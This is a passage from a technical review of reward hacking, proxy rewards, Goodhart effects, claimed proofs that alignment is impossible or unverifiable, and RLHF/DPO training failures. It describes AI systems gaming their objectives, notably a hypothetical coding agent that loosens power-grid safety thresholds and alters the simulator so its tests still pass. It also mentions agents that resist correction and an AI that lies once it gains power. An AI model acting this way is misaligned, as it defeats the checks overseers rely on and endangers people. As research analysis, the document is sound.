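*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how engineers choose proxies in practice. Suppose a few self-driving cars have to reduce everyone's commuting time on a road full of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy, because when people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that cars trained to maximise average speed could block the on-ramps, which keeps traffic fast for those already on the highway.

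Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of a *base policy*, such as normal driving or the starting model in RLHF. They define reward hacking as when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's. This definition excludes mediocre results that are no worse than the base policy's. It also excludes bad results from maximising the opposite of the true reward, which is not a reasonable proxy.

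They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. If we measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy, the bound is

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r.

Here χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, under the base policy, of (ratio − 1)², where the ratio is how often a state and action occur together under the new policy divided by how often they do under the base policy. The bound holds because the proxy is r times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with it, and changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²).

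For example, let r = 0.8 and χ² = 1. If the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by only half a standard deviation, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement. Engineers can use χ² as a penalty during training, and a better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

The penalty applies to the states a policy reaches as well as to its actions. This matters when a small change in action can have a large effect, as on a cliff road, where a slight change in steering can send a car over the edge. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In all four, it prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty on actions alone. The usual penalty was also hard to tune in some of them.

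The drawback is that the policy can't move far from the base policy. A new strategy gets a high penalty if the base policy never tries it, even if people would love it. The base policy is also a low standard if it is flawed, as with the human drivers who roll through stop signs.

### Missing features and small errors

A proxy can work well at first and become harmful later. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent with limited resources whose proxy leaves out some things people care about. It gives conditions under which optimising any such proxy indefinitely makes people's utility arbitrarily low.

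Suppose a delivery company has ten hours of staff time a day for speed and safety, and its utility is log(speed hours) + log(safety hours). At the start, it spends one hour on each and leaves the other eight unused. The proxy counts only speed.

| Speed hours | Safety hours | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The agent first uses the spare hours, which helps. Once these run out, it can only gain speed by cutting safety. The best split is five hours each, with a utility of 3.22.

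The unlimited loss depends on the shape of the utility function. If we replace the logarithms with square roots, an agent that uses all ten hours always gets a utility of at least 3.16, and the maximum is 4.47. Skalse and colleagues also note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result requires diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs. As remedies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the reward refer to the whole state or updating the proxy over time. In the example, the company could add safety to the proxy as soon as it noticed the cuts.

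A proxy that includes everything that matters but is slightly wrong can also fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows this with a proxy that gives a small reward for something useful only as a means. In a version of its example, a robot earns 100 for each delivery, which takes about 100 hours, so deliveries earn it about 1 per hour. It has to charge before each trip, so the engineers also give it 5 for every hour at the charger. The robot then maximises its reward by charging forever and never delivering anything.

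If the proxy is never off by more than c per step, maximising it exactly loses at most 2c per step, because the proxy can overrate the chosen policy by c and underrate the best one by c. With c = 5, this bound allows a loss of 10 per hour, far more than the robot could earn, which is about 1 per hour at best.

### Rare, extreme errors

In RLHF, the KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it does depends on how rare extreme errors are. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

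Suppose a policy produces responses with an error above t with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the starting model. This raises the average reward by roughly 10 or more. Its KL divergence from the starting model depends on how often the starting model makes such errors:

| Error above t | New probability | KL if the starting probability is 1/t² | KL if the starting probability is e^(−t) |
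|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve a given increase in reward with almost no KL penalty by choosing rarer and more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If true utility is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because the policy is almost the same as the starting model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that training hardly improves true utility.

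The χ² divergence is about 100 in every row for the 1/t² tail, so a penalty on it would detect what the KL penalty misses. A χ² penalty can still fail when the tail is even heavier.

Training does not necessarily find these policies. With heavy-tailed rewards, the usual RLHF objective has no optimum, because Z(x) in the exact solution is infinite. Kwa and colleagues expect that the KL divergence would usually grow with the reward, which may or may not improve utility. They are more worried about systems that hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, because rare, extreme errors are then the most efficient way to raise the reward.

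If utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected utility grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, even though the proxy is wrong. This result requires independence. For example, if utility is V and the error is X = −2V, the error can be light-tailed, but the proxy is V − 2V = −V, so optimising it lowers utility. Kwa and colleagues accept that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of utility.

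They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 sequences from a chatbot with the larger one. The rewards looked light-tailed in most cases and ambiguous in one. A sample of this size could easily miss errors that occur once in a million responses, so they also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is good evidence that these two models don't have the problem, although other reward models might. Engineers can prevent the problem by capping the reward.

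### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses "catastrophe" in a stronger sense. It studies an agent that knows its environment and exactly maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. Its example is a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, the agent loosens the thresholds and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would do little harm, because it couldn't get its code accepted.

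One way to define a catastrophic result is as one whose value falls below some threshold between two baselines. The first baseline is the value of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want, like that of a robot with random settings that falls over and lies there. The second is the value of competently maximising a reward unrelated to what people want. On this account, the second value is much lower, since the agent might rearrange the whole world.

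Their main theorem says how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. It is at least

(1/p) · KL(T ‖ v),

where T is the threshold and v is slightly above the value of maximising an unrelated reward. KL(T ‖ v) is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities T and v. The number p measures how reachable outcomes are. For any particular outcome, take the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, and average this over the possible environments. p is the largest of these averages.

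Suppose T = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p is one in a billion. The divergence is about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each comparison from a human rater provides at most one bit, so RLHF would need billions of comparisons. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, which is not much text. Marklund and colleagues think the proxy could need far more, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because they think describing even one safe outcome could take terabytes. Nobody has measured p or v for a real system.

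The proof also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about another, even if the two differ by a single keystroke. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes with the same reward, and p then measures how reachable a whole group is. If the agent can almost always reach any given group, 1/p is close to 1 and the requirement falls to about 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that groups may be as hard to reach as single outcomes, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the central question of how far people's values generalise from one situation to another.

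Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask instead whether a safety test can exclude every catastrophic proxy. Their test limits the fraction of states where the agent's values differ from people's. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, and the trains crash if both turn. The agent's values match people's in three of the four settings, but it gives the crash the highest value, so with enough optimising power it will cause the crash. With 30 switches there are over a billion settings, and one wrong value is still enough to cause a crash.

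This result assumes that people don't consider any state perfect, so a proxy can always rate the worst state above everything else. If people give some states the maximum value, a proxy that is wrong about one state can at most tie the worst state with them. The outcome then depends on which of the tied states the agent picks.

For continuous worlds, Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic proxy passes the test however strict the test is, as long as it allows some error. The proof builds this proxy by adding a very thin spike to people's true values at the worst possible state. Unlimited data covering every state would reveal the spike, so this is not an objective-level failure. They also say that their result shows only that such a proxy exists, and that training wouldn't naturally produce the spike.

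Their third result, which doesn't depend on a spike, concerns an agent that cares about everything people care about but values the trade-offs differently. For example, a restaurant's owner wants to balance the number of meals against customer satisfaction, but an agent that gives more weight to the number may serve as many terrible meals as it can. Cross and colleagues show that some such proxy leads to an outcome as bad as the worst option on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. If every option on the frontier is acceptable, an agent that maximises the wrong trade-off still does an acceptable job.

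### Optimising less and correcting the reward

The catastrophe theorems concern agents that fully maximise a fixed reward, so engineers can avoid their conclusions by limiting the optimisation or changing the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call "Goldilocks' law", which shows that a proxy with very little information can be useful with the right KL penalty. For any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy with that much information and some penalty give a better expected result than the best policy chosen without information. The result assumes that the policies tied for best without information are not all equally good in reality. It doesn't give a way to find the right penalty, and the improvement may be tiny.

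A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation more directly. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the starting model's actions, ranked by proxy reward, instead of always choosing the highest-ranked one. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting model. If the starting model causes a disaster once in a million actions and q is 1%, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000 actions.

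To see how the choice of q matters, suppose one response in 1,000 is excellent, with true and proxy rewards of 10. One in 10,000 is worthless but gets a proxy reward of 100 by mistake. All other responses get 0 for both rewards.

| Fraction q | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 100% (starting model) | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9 |
| 0.01% | 0 |

At 0.01%, the quantiliser chooses only mistakes. Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in the quality of models trained with RLHF. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for policies that, like a quantiliser, pick at random among responses above some proxy reward. When the errors are independent of utility, average utility returns to the starting model's as the threshold rises if the errors have a much heavier tail than utility, but keeps growing if their tail is light enough and utility has no upper limit. Cross and colleagues recommend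 quantilisers partly because they may be easier to correct than an agent that maximises utility, which might resist correction.

Marklund and colleagues also note that their theorem no longer applies if the reward can change after the agent starts acting. People could object to what they see, or the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a method of this kind for repairing a handwritten reward. They train a policy on the proxy, ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, learn a correction to add to the proxy, and repeat. The method keeps the correction close to zero where the proxy already matches people's preferences, and otherwise lowers the reward for the behaviour people rejected. It does this rather than raise the reward for the behaviour they preferred because most reward hacking exploits rewards that are too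 high.

On tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, this method found good policies with far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The corrected reward may still be hackable in Skalse's sense. For example, if the engineers change the cleaning robot's proxy from [1,1,0] to [1,1,0.9], the new proxy still ranks some random policies wrongly, but a robot that maximises it will clean the kitchen. The comparisons in these experiments came from simulated raters who followed the Bradley-Terry model. People who can't see what an agent has done to the simulator may not know there is anything to correct.

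## Do proofs that alignment cannot be computed or verified concern the objective?

A correct reward function is of little use if nobody can convey it to the AI system or check that the system follows it. Several proofs that alignment is impossible concern these two tasks. Most would apply to any objective, so a better reward wouldn't help, but more data or a system that is easier to check might.

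### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) treats alignment as a communication problem. N agents, some human and some artificial, have to agree on M objectives, each of which assigns a number to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They succeed if, for each objective, their estimates end up within ε of one another with probability at least 1 − δ.

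Nayebi proves lower bounds on what this costs in the worst case:

| Agents | What the bound counts | Cost grows at least like |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power, any way of communicating | Bits exchanged | M · N² · log(1/ε) |
| Unlimited computing power, with further assumptions about how they communicate | Bits exchanged | M · N² · D, roughly |
| Limited computing power, learning about the world from samples | Calls to a subroutine | M · N · e^D |

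The log(1/ε) in the first row comes from the precision required, since giving a number between 0 and 1 to within 1% takes about 7 bits. The N² arises because every agent has to agree with every other. If AI systems only have to agree with people and not with one another, the number of bits grows with N instead of N².

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The first bound doesn't show this unless M, the number of objectives, is enormous. Bounds of this kind leave out a constant factor. If that factor is 1, a person and an AI that have to agree on a million objectives to within 1% need to exchange about 27 million bits, or 3.3 megabytes, which is about the size of a photo. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if every state of the world needs its own objective, because a machine with only 300 on-off switches has more states than the observable universe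 has atoms.

Nayebi also gives algorithms that do reach agreement, so the bounds describe how much communication alignment requires and do not rule it out. Because the agents succeed with unlimited communication, the failure is not in the objective itself, but it can lead to one that is. Engineers who lack the resources to cover all M objectives will leave some out of the reward, and no amount of training on that reward will restore them. Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of objectives that people can agree on.

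Agreement in this sense is also symmetrical, so it counts as success if the people adopt the AI's estimates. The framework measures how hard it is for the agents to agree, but not whether they agree on the right thing.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Nayebi also states that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when the state space is large and the number of samples is finite, because the samples miss rare states in which the system does great harm. Suppose there are 1,000 such states, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given sample. A million samples will miss about 368 of them, but twenty million will almost certainly include them all.

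Missing a state does no harm if the system can work out the right behaviour from similar states. But the bound has to hold for every possible objective, including those where the value of one state reveals nothing about the value of any other. As with the catastrophe theorem of Marklund and colleagues, how much the bound matters in practice depends largely on whether people's wishes really are this unrelated from one state to the next.

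The problem is an estimation error, because unlimited data would remove it. It is therefore "inevitable" only when the number of samples is fixed and there are enough rare, unrelated dangers. The hackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues, by contrast, applies even when both reward functions are known exactly. Nayebi advises concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly. If engineers made the 1,000 dangerous states a tenth of their data, 200,000 samples would almost certainly include them all, but the engineers would have to know which states were dangerous.

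### No checker for every program

Once a system exists, people may want proof that it is safe. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on a program's output for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others don't.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever open a certain valve. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, blocking any command from P to open the valve, and then opens the valve itself. The new program opens the valve if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

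The proof does not depend on the valve. The same argument shows that no algorithm can decide whether a program will ever print the number 7, so the difficulty does not come from human values being vague or complicated. Tolerating a few errors does not help either. The new program opens the valve either on every input or on none, so the same proof shows that no algorithm can decide whether a program opens the valve on at most 1% of inputs.

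*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But it also points out that engineers who choose which program to build can make it provably aligned by building it from a finite set of operations that they have already proved aligned.

For example, suppose a heating system has a complicated planner that proposes a temperature, and a simple last step that replaces anything above 25 degrees with 25. If the planner takes too long, the last step uses 18. We can prove that the system never sets the temperature above 25 without understanding the planner. A checker can accept designs like this and reject everything it can't prove safe. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the checker will reject some safe programs, but engineers don't have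 to use those.

A proof like this shows only that the system satisfies the stated property. The heating system could follow its rule and still leave the house at 5 degrees all winter. Verification therefore needs someone to write down what people want, and if they get it wrong, even a correct proof does not reduce the objective gap.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that restricting AI to finite programs that always halt, as Melo and colleagues propose, isn't enough. An algorithm can check any one finite system by going through every case. But Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every property expressible in first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI able to modify itself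 needs a guarantee that covers all finite systems, because nobody knows which one it will become.

Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. For certain safety properties and ways of modifying programs, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next modification will preserve the property. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

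This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the heating system rewrites its planner every night but can't change the last step. Its behaviour may never stop changing, but the proof about 25 degrees still covers every future version. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but not a proof about one program and its future versions.

Gumbau Mezquita does discuss protections of this kind, but counts them as sacrifices because the system gives up some of its freedom to modify itself. That is fair, but the remaining claim is only that nobody can certify in advance a system that may turn into anything, which is much less surprising.

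The paper also argues that AI supervisors can't solve the problem, since a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. But the supervisor doesn't need to be so capable if the AI has to supply a proof that each modification is safe, a method known as proof-carrying code. Checking the steps of a proof is much easier than finding it, so the supervisor can be a short program that people verify once. Gumbau Mezquita counts this method as another sacrifice, and the AI does have to give up any modification it can't prove safe.

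### Hard to check in the worst case

Questions about how a neural network of fixed size behaves on a finite set of inputs are always decidable, because a computer could try every input, but the number of inputs can make this impractical. Computer scientists call a problem *NP-complete* if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and a fast method for finding solutions would give fast methods for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. "Fast" and "quickly" mean that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

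The problem of deciding whether any input makes a network misbehave is in NP, because a bad input, once found, can be checked by running the network. The reverse question, whether the network is safe on every input, is coNP-complete. Großmann reports that Agarwal (2026) proved that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) for networks that pass information straight from input to output. The same check is undecidable for architectures that can run any program.

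Smaller networks aren't necessarily easier to check. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is still NP-complete when each layer has only four units, as long as the network can have many layers. Checking is easier if all the weights are positive or zero and the network uses the common ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, because raising an input can then never lower the output. Engineers can find the highest possible output by running the network once, with every input at its maximum. But these restrictions cause approximation error, because such a network can't represent a rule like "open the vent at medium temperatures only".

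So if P and NP differ, no algorithm can check every network both quickly and correctly. A typical network may still be easy to check, and engineers may be able to design one that is. Schools, for example, produce timetables even though timetabling is NP-hard.

### How much error the hardness proof allows

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that checking whether a policy is safe remains coNP-complete even if people tolerate a small error rate. The proof takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and defines a policy whose input is the values of those variables. The policy acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. It is therefore perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values, and deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete.

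If the formula is false for even one combination, the policy's error rate is at least 2^(−m). The proof therefore works for any tolerance below 2^(−m), but not above it. Yao thinks that high-stakes systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion and that this tolerance is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But one in a billion is below 2^(−m) only when m is at most 29, which means at most 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. For more complex systems, the proof does not cover this tolerance.

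Engineers can use random testing there instead. If a system fails on more than one input in 1,000, it has at most about a 1% chance of passing 4,600 random tests, while a perfectly safe system always passes. For a tolerance of one in a billion, engineers would need 4.6 billion tests. That is a lot of tests, but the number doesn't depend on how complex the system is.

The tests have to resemble the situations in which people will use the system. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* compares an AI that tells people the truth with one that tells them the truth until it gains power over humanity and then lies. The essay is right that testing outputs can't distinguish them, because no safety test can give an AI that power. But this is again a limit of the data, since the objective may already penalise the lie, and data from every situation would expose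 it.

Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI will seek out rare inputs that let it exploit its rules, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to want a guarantee for every input, but the hardness result applies to methods that must work for every *network*, and engineers need a guarantee only for the network they deploy.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

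None of the bounds above depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic problem, takes exponential time. Many hardness results in computer science relied on it for decades. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Nayebi's bounds are on the number of messages and samples, and the undecidability results require no unproved assumption. The practical force of the NP-hardness and coNP-completeness results depends on whether P equals NP.

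Some of the language around these bounds is harder to defend. Yao says that verification time grows exponentially, and warns that a check could take longer than the age of the universe. Even if P and NP differ, coNP-completeness rules out only methods whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Many growth rates lie between that and exponential growth. Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT has one of them, because its running time of 2^o(n) grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables, n.

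Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar mistake about single finite systems. Checking them can be *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The paper assumes that some of these problems have no fast solution and infers that some safety checks take exponential time. But as with coNP-completeness, the assumption rules out only fast methods.

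### Do safe policies have zero volume?

Yao claims that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights form a set of *measure zero*, even if "safe" only means staying a certain distance from danger. Such a set takes up no volume in the space around it, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper, so a point chosen at random will almost surely miss it.

A network with one weight refutes this. Suppose it multiplies a sensor reading between 0 and 1 by its weight w, and any output above 1 is dangerous. Every w from 0 to 0.9 is safe, even if the reading is too high by 0.1, and these weights fill an interval of length 0.9, not zero.

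Yao wrongly concludes that there are unsafe settings of the weights arbitrarily close to every safe one. The proof shows only that a small change to the weights can reduce the safety margin. If the margin is twice what people require, a small enough change leaves it above the requirement. Yao's experiment also contradicts the theorem. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%. Yao presents this as support because safe policies were rare, but if they had measure zero, as the theorem claims, the experiment would almost certainly have found none.

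Another theorem in the paper is meant to extend impossibility results for perfect safety to any positive tolerance. Its proof wrongly treats the policies that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one. Every policy with an error rate below 1% also has one below 2%, but a policy with an error rate of 1.5% meets only the looser limit.

Measure-zero claims can be true when the target is exact. If people want an output of exactly 0.5 when the reading is 1, only w = 0.5 works, but allowing an error of 0.01 turns this point into an interval. Rarity alone also doesn't make a target hard to reach, because training doesn't choose weights at random. Yao assumes that a typical training path misses any set this thin, which is reasonable for a path unrelated to the target. But gradient descent, the standard training method, moves in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.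 If the loss is the squared distance to a single point, a step size of 0.1 cuts the distance by 20% each time, taking it from 10 to below 0.01 in 31 steps, however many weights there are. Losses in real networks are harder to minimise than this.

The same is true of Yao's argument from counting. There are 2^1024 ways to assign yes or no to every ten-bit input, so if only one of them is safe, a random choice has almost no chance of being right. But only one of them correctly tells whether two five-bit numbers add up to more than 31, and a few lines of code can compute it. Even if the argument worked, it would show that good policies are hard to find, which is a problem of optimisation rather than of the objective.

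### The claim that perfect alignment is impossible

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, April 2026) makes the broader claim to have proved that misalignment is inevitable and full control of AI agents is impossible.

The proof in the *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* is about whether an agent's outputs eventually become constant. It uses an agent that simulates a program. If the program finishes, the agent's outputs become constant; otherwise they keep changing. A method that could always tell whether an agent's outputs will become constant could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which is impossible. The supplement then states that steering an AI is impossible "for exactly the same reason".

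The first part is correct for agents with unlimited memory, but it doesn't follow that they can't be steered, because it is sometimes possible to control a system without predicting what it would otherwise have done. Suppose the agent alternates between "yes" and "no" until the program finishes, and then says "yes" forever. It may be impossible to predict whether the agent will settle on one answer, but anyone can make it settle by adding a last step that replaces every answer with "yes".

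Settling down is also different from being aligned, because an agent can settle on a harmful answer, and a helpful agent may keep changing its answers as the facts change. The proof would work for any objective because none appears in it.

Tolerating small errors wouldn't make a general method for predicting whether agents settle possible, because the changes in output can be as large as you like. Prediction is possible for some restricted agents. A language model with a fixed context window, no outside storage and no randomness has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually return to one of them and repeat itself. A computer with enough time and memory could therefore work out whether it settles. Many real agents have outside storage, but people can limit it or ask only about the first million outputs.

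King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, which quotes the senior author, Hector Zenil, describes the result more narrowly, as showing that "perfect guaranteed alignment" is impossible. Undecidability rules out a general procedure that certifies every possible agent, but a particular agent may still have a guarantee, as the heating system does for one modest property.

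Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also argue that if no single AI can be perfectly controlled, a variety of AI systems with different goals could keep one another in check. They ran ten ethical debates among commercial chatbots and among open models. A human tried to change the chatbots' positions, and two of the open models played that role in their group. The open models changed their positions more often and expressed a wider range of views. Because the challengers differed, it is hard to know how much of this was due to the models. The experiment also measured changes of opinion, not whether variety prevented harm.

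The supplement argues that if the agents' goals are unrelated, the chance that all of them are harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. With five independent agents that each have a 10% chance of being harmful, that chance is one in 100,000. But models trained on similar data are unlikely to be independent. And if one harmful agent is enough to cause damage, using five independent agents instead of one raises the risk from 10% to 41%.

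## Which failures come from the optimiser, the data or the model's capacity?

Many failures of real systems would disappear under the test for objective-level failures, because they come from the training algorithm, gaps in the data or a model that is too limited. From the outside, they can look just like the failures in the theorems, because in both cases the system scores well on its training objective but does the wrong thing.

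### When training makes the preferred answer less likely

For each comparison, DPO's loss depends only on how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall while both probabilities drop, as long as the rejected response's probability drops faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a drop in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*.

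Researchers trained small language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as low as 3%, averaged over ten runs. This was harmless, because the probability went to variants such as "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

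The gradient explains why. A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, **h**, and has another list, **W**, for each word it could produce next. The word's score is the inner product of the two, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", gradient descent moves **h** in the direction **W**(No) − **W**(Never). This changes the score of every other word v too, in proportion to

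**W**(v) · (**W**(No) − **W**(Never)).

Whatever "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out in the difference. Suppose the words have the following vectors and one step moves **h** by (1, 0), which is exactly **W**(No) − **W**(Never):

| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | −1 | 85% | 45% |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −2 | 10% | 2% |
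| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 | 5% | 53% |

"No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the loss has improved. But the model's most likely answer is "Yes". Training also adjusts the word vectors, which raises the score of "No" directly, so displacement happens only when the effect in the table is stronger than this increase.

The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues had each of two chatbots write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained the chatbots with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training pairs were often as similar as "No" and "Never". On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on new prompts were similar. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this, because the models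 were trained only to refuse.

This failure comes from both the data and the optimiser. A comparison between "No" and "Never" doesn't constrain the probability of "Yes", so the loss can be arbitrarily low whatever that probability is, and gradient descent determines its value. With unlimited comparisons that include "Yes", and a policy that can represent any distribution, the exact optimum would give "Yes" the probability appropriate to its reward.

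The remedies change the data or the loss. Razin and colleagues developed a score for how similarly the model represents two responses. It adds up the **h** vectors for each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. In a standard dataset, pairs with high scores caused severe displacement, while pairs with low scores made the preferred responses more likely. The number of characters the responses shared predicted almost nothing. Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the fall, but raised the refusal rate less.

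### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

RLHF can fail to learn even when its reward model ranks every response correctly. The last stage of RLHF usually relies on *policy gradient* methods, which sample responses from the policy and make those with above-average rewards more likely. If every response y has its own adjustable score, the derivative of the average reward with respect to that score is

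π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

Suppose a policy chooses A and B half the time each. If A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, the derivative for A is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which is 50 times smaller. Both reward models rank A above B, but the policy learns much more slowly from the second.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this lower bound 10 times larger. They show that low variance keeps both the initial gradient and its rate of growth small. The proof needs both results because a gradient that starts small could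 otherwise grow quickly.

Engineers can multiply rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 by a constant, but that doesn't help if the reward model uses most of its range on responses the policy almost never gives. Reward variance is also low when good responses are very rare. If one response in 1,000 gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the derivative for the good response is about 0.001.

To test this, the researchers used one reward model as the true reward and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several proxies. One proxy ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses nearly equal rewards. It raised the true reward much more slowly than proxies that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own responses correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across this handful of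 reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and a negative correlation with accuracy.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

If the optimum stays the same, slow learning is an optimisation error, and longer training removes it. But shrinking the rewards can change the optimum, because it has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty. Training the reward model on comparisons of the policy's own responses is a better remedy than longer training. In the 2.8-billion-parameter experiment, replacing all the comparisons from other sources with these raised the reward variance from 0.31 to 0.63 and accuracy on the policy's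 responses from 59% to 66%.

### Overoptimisation

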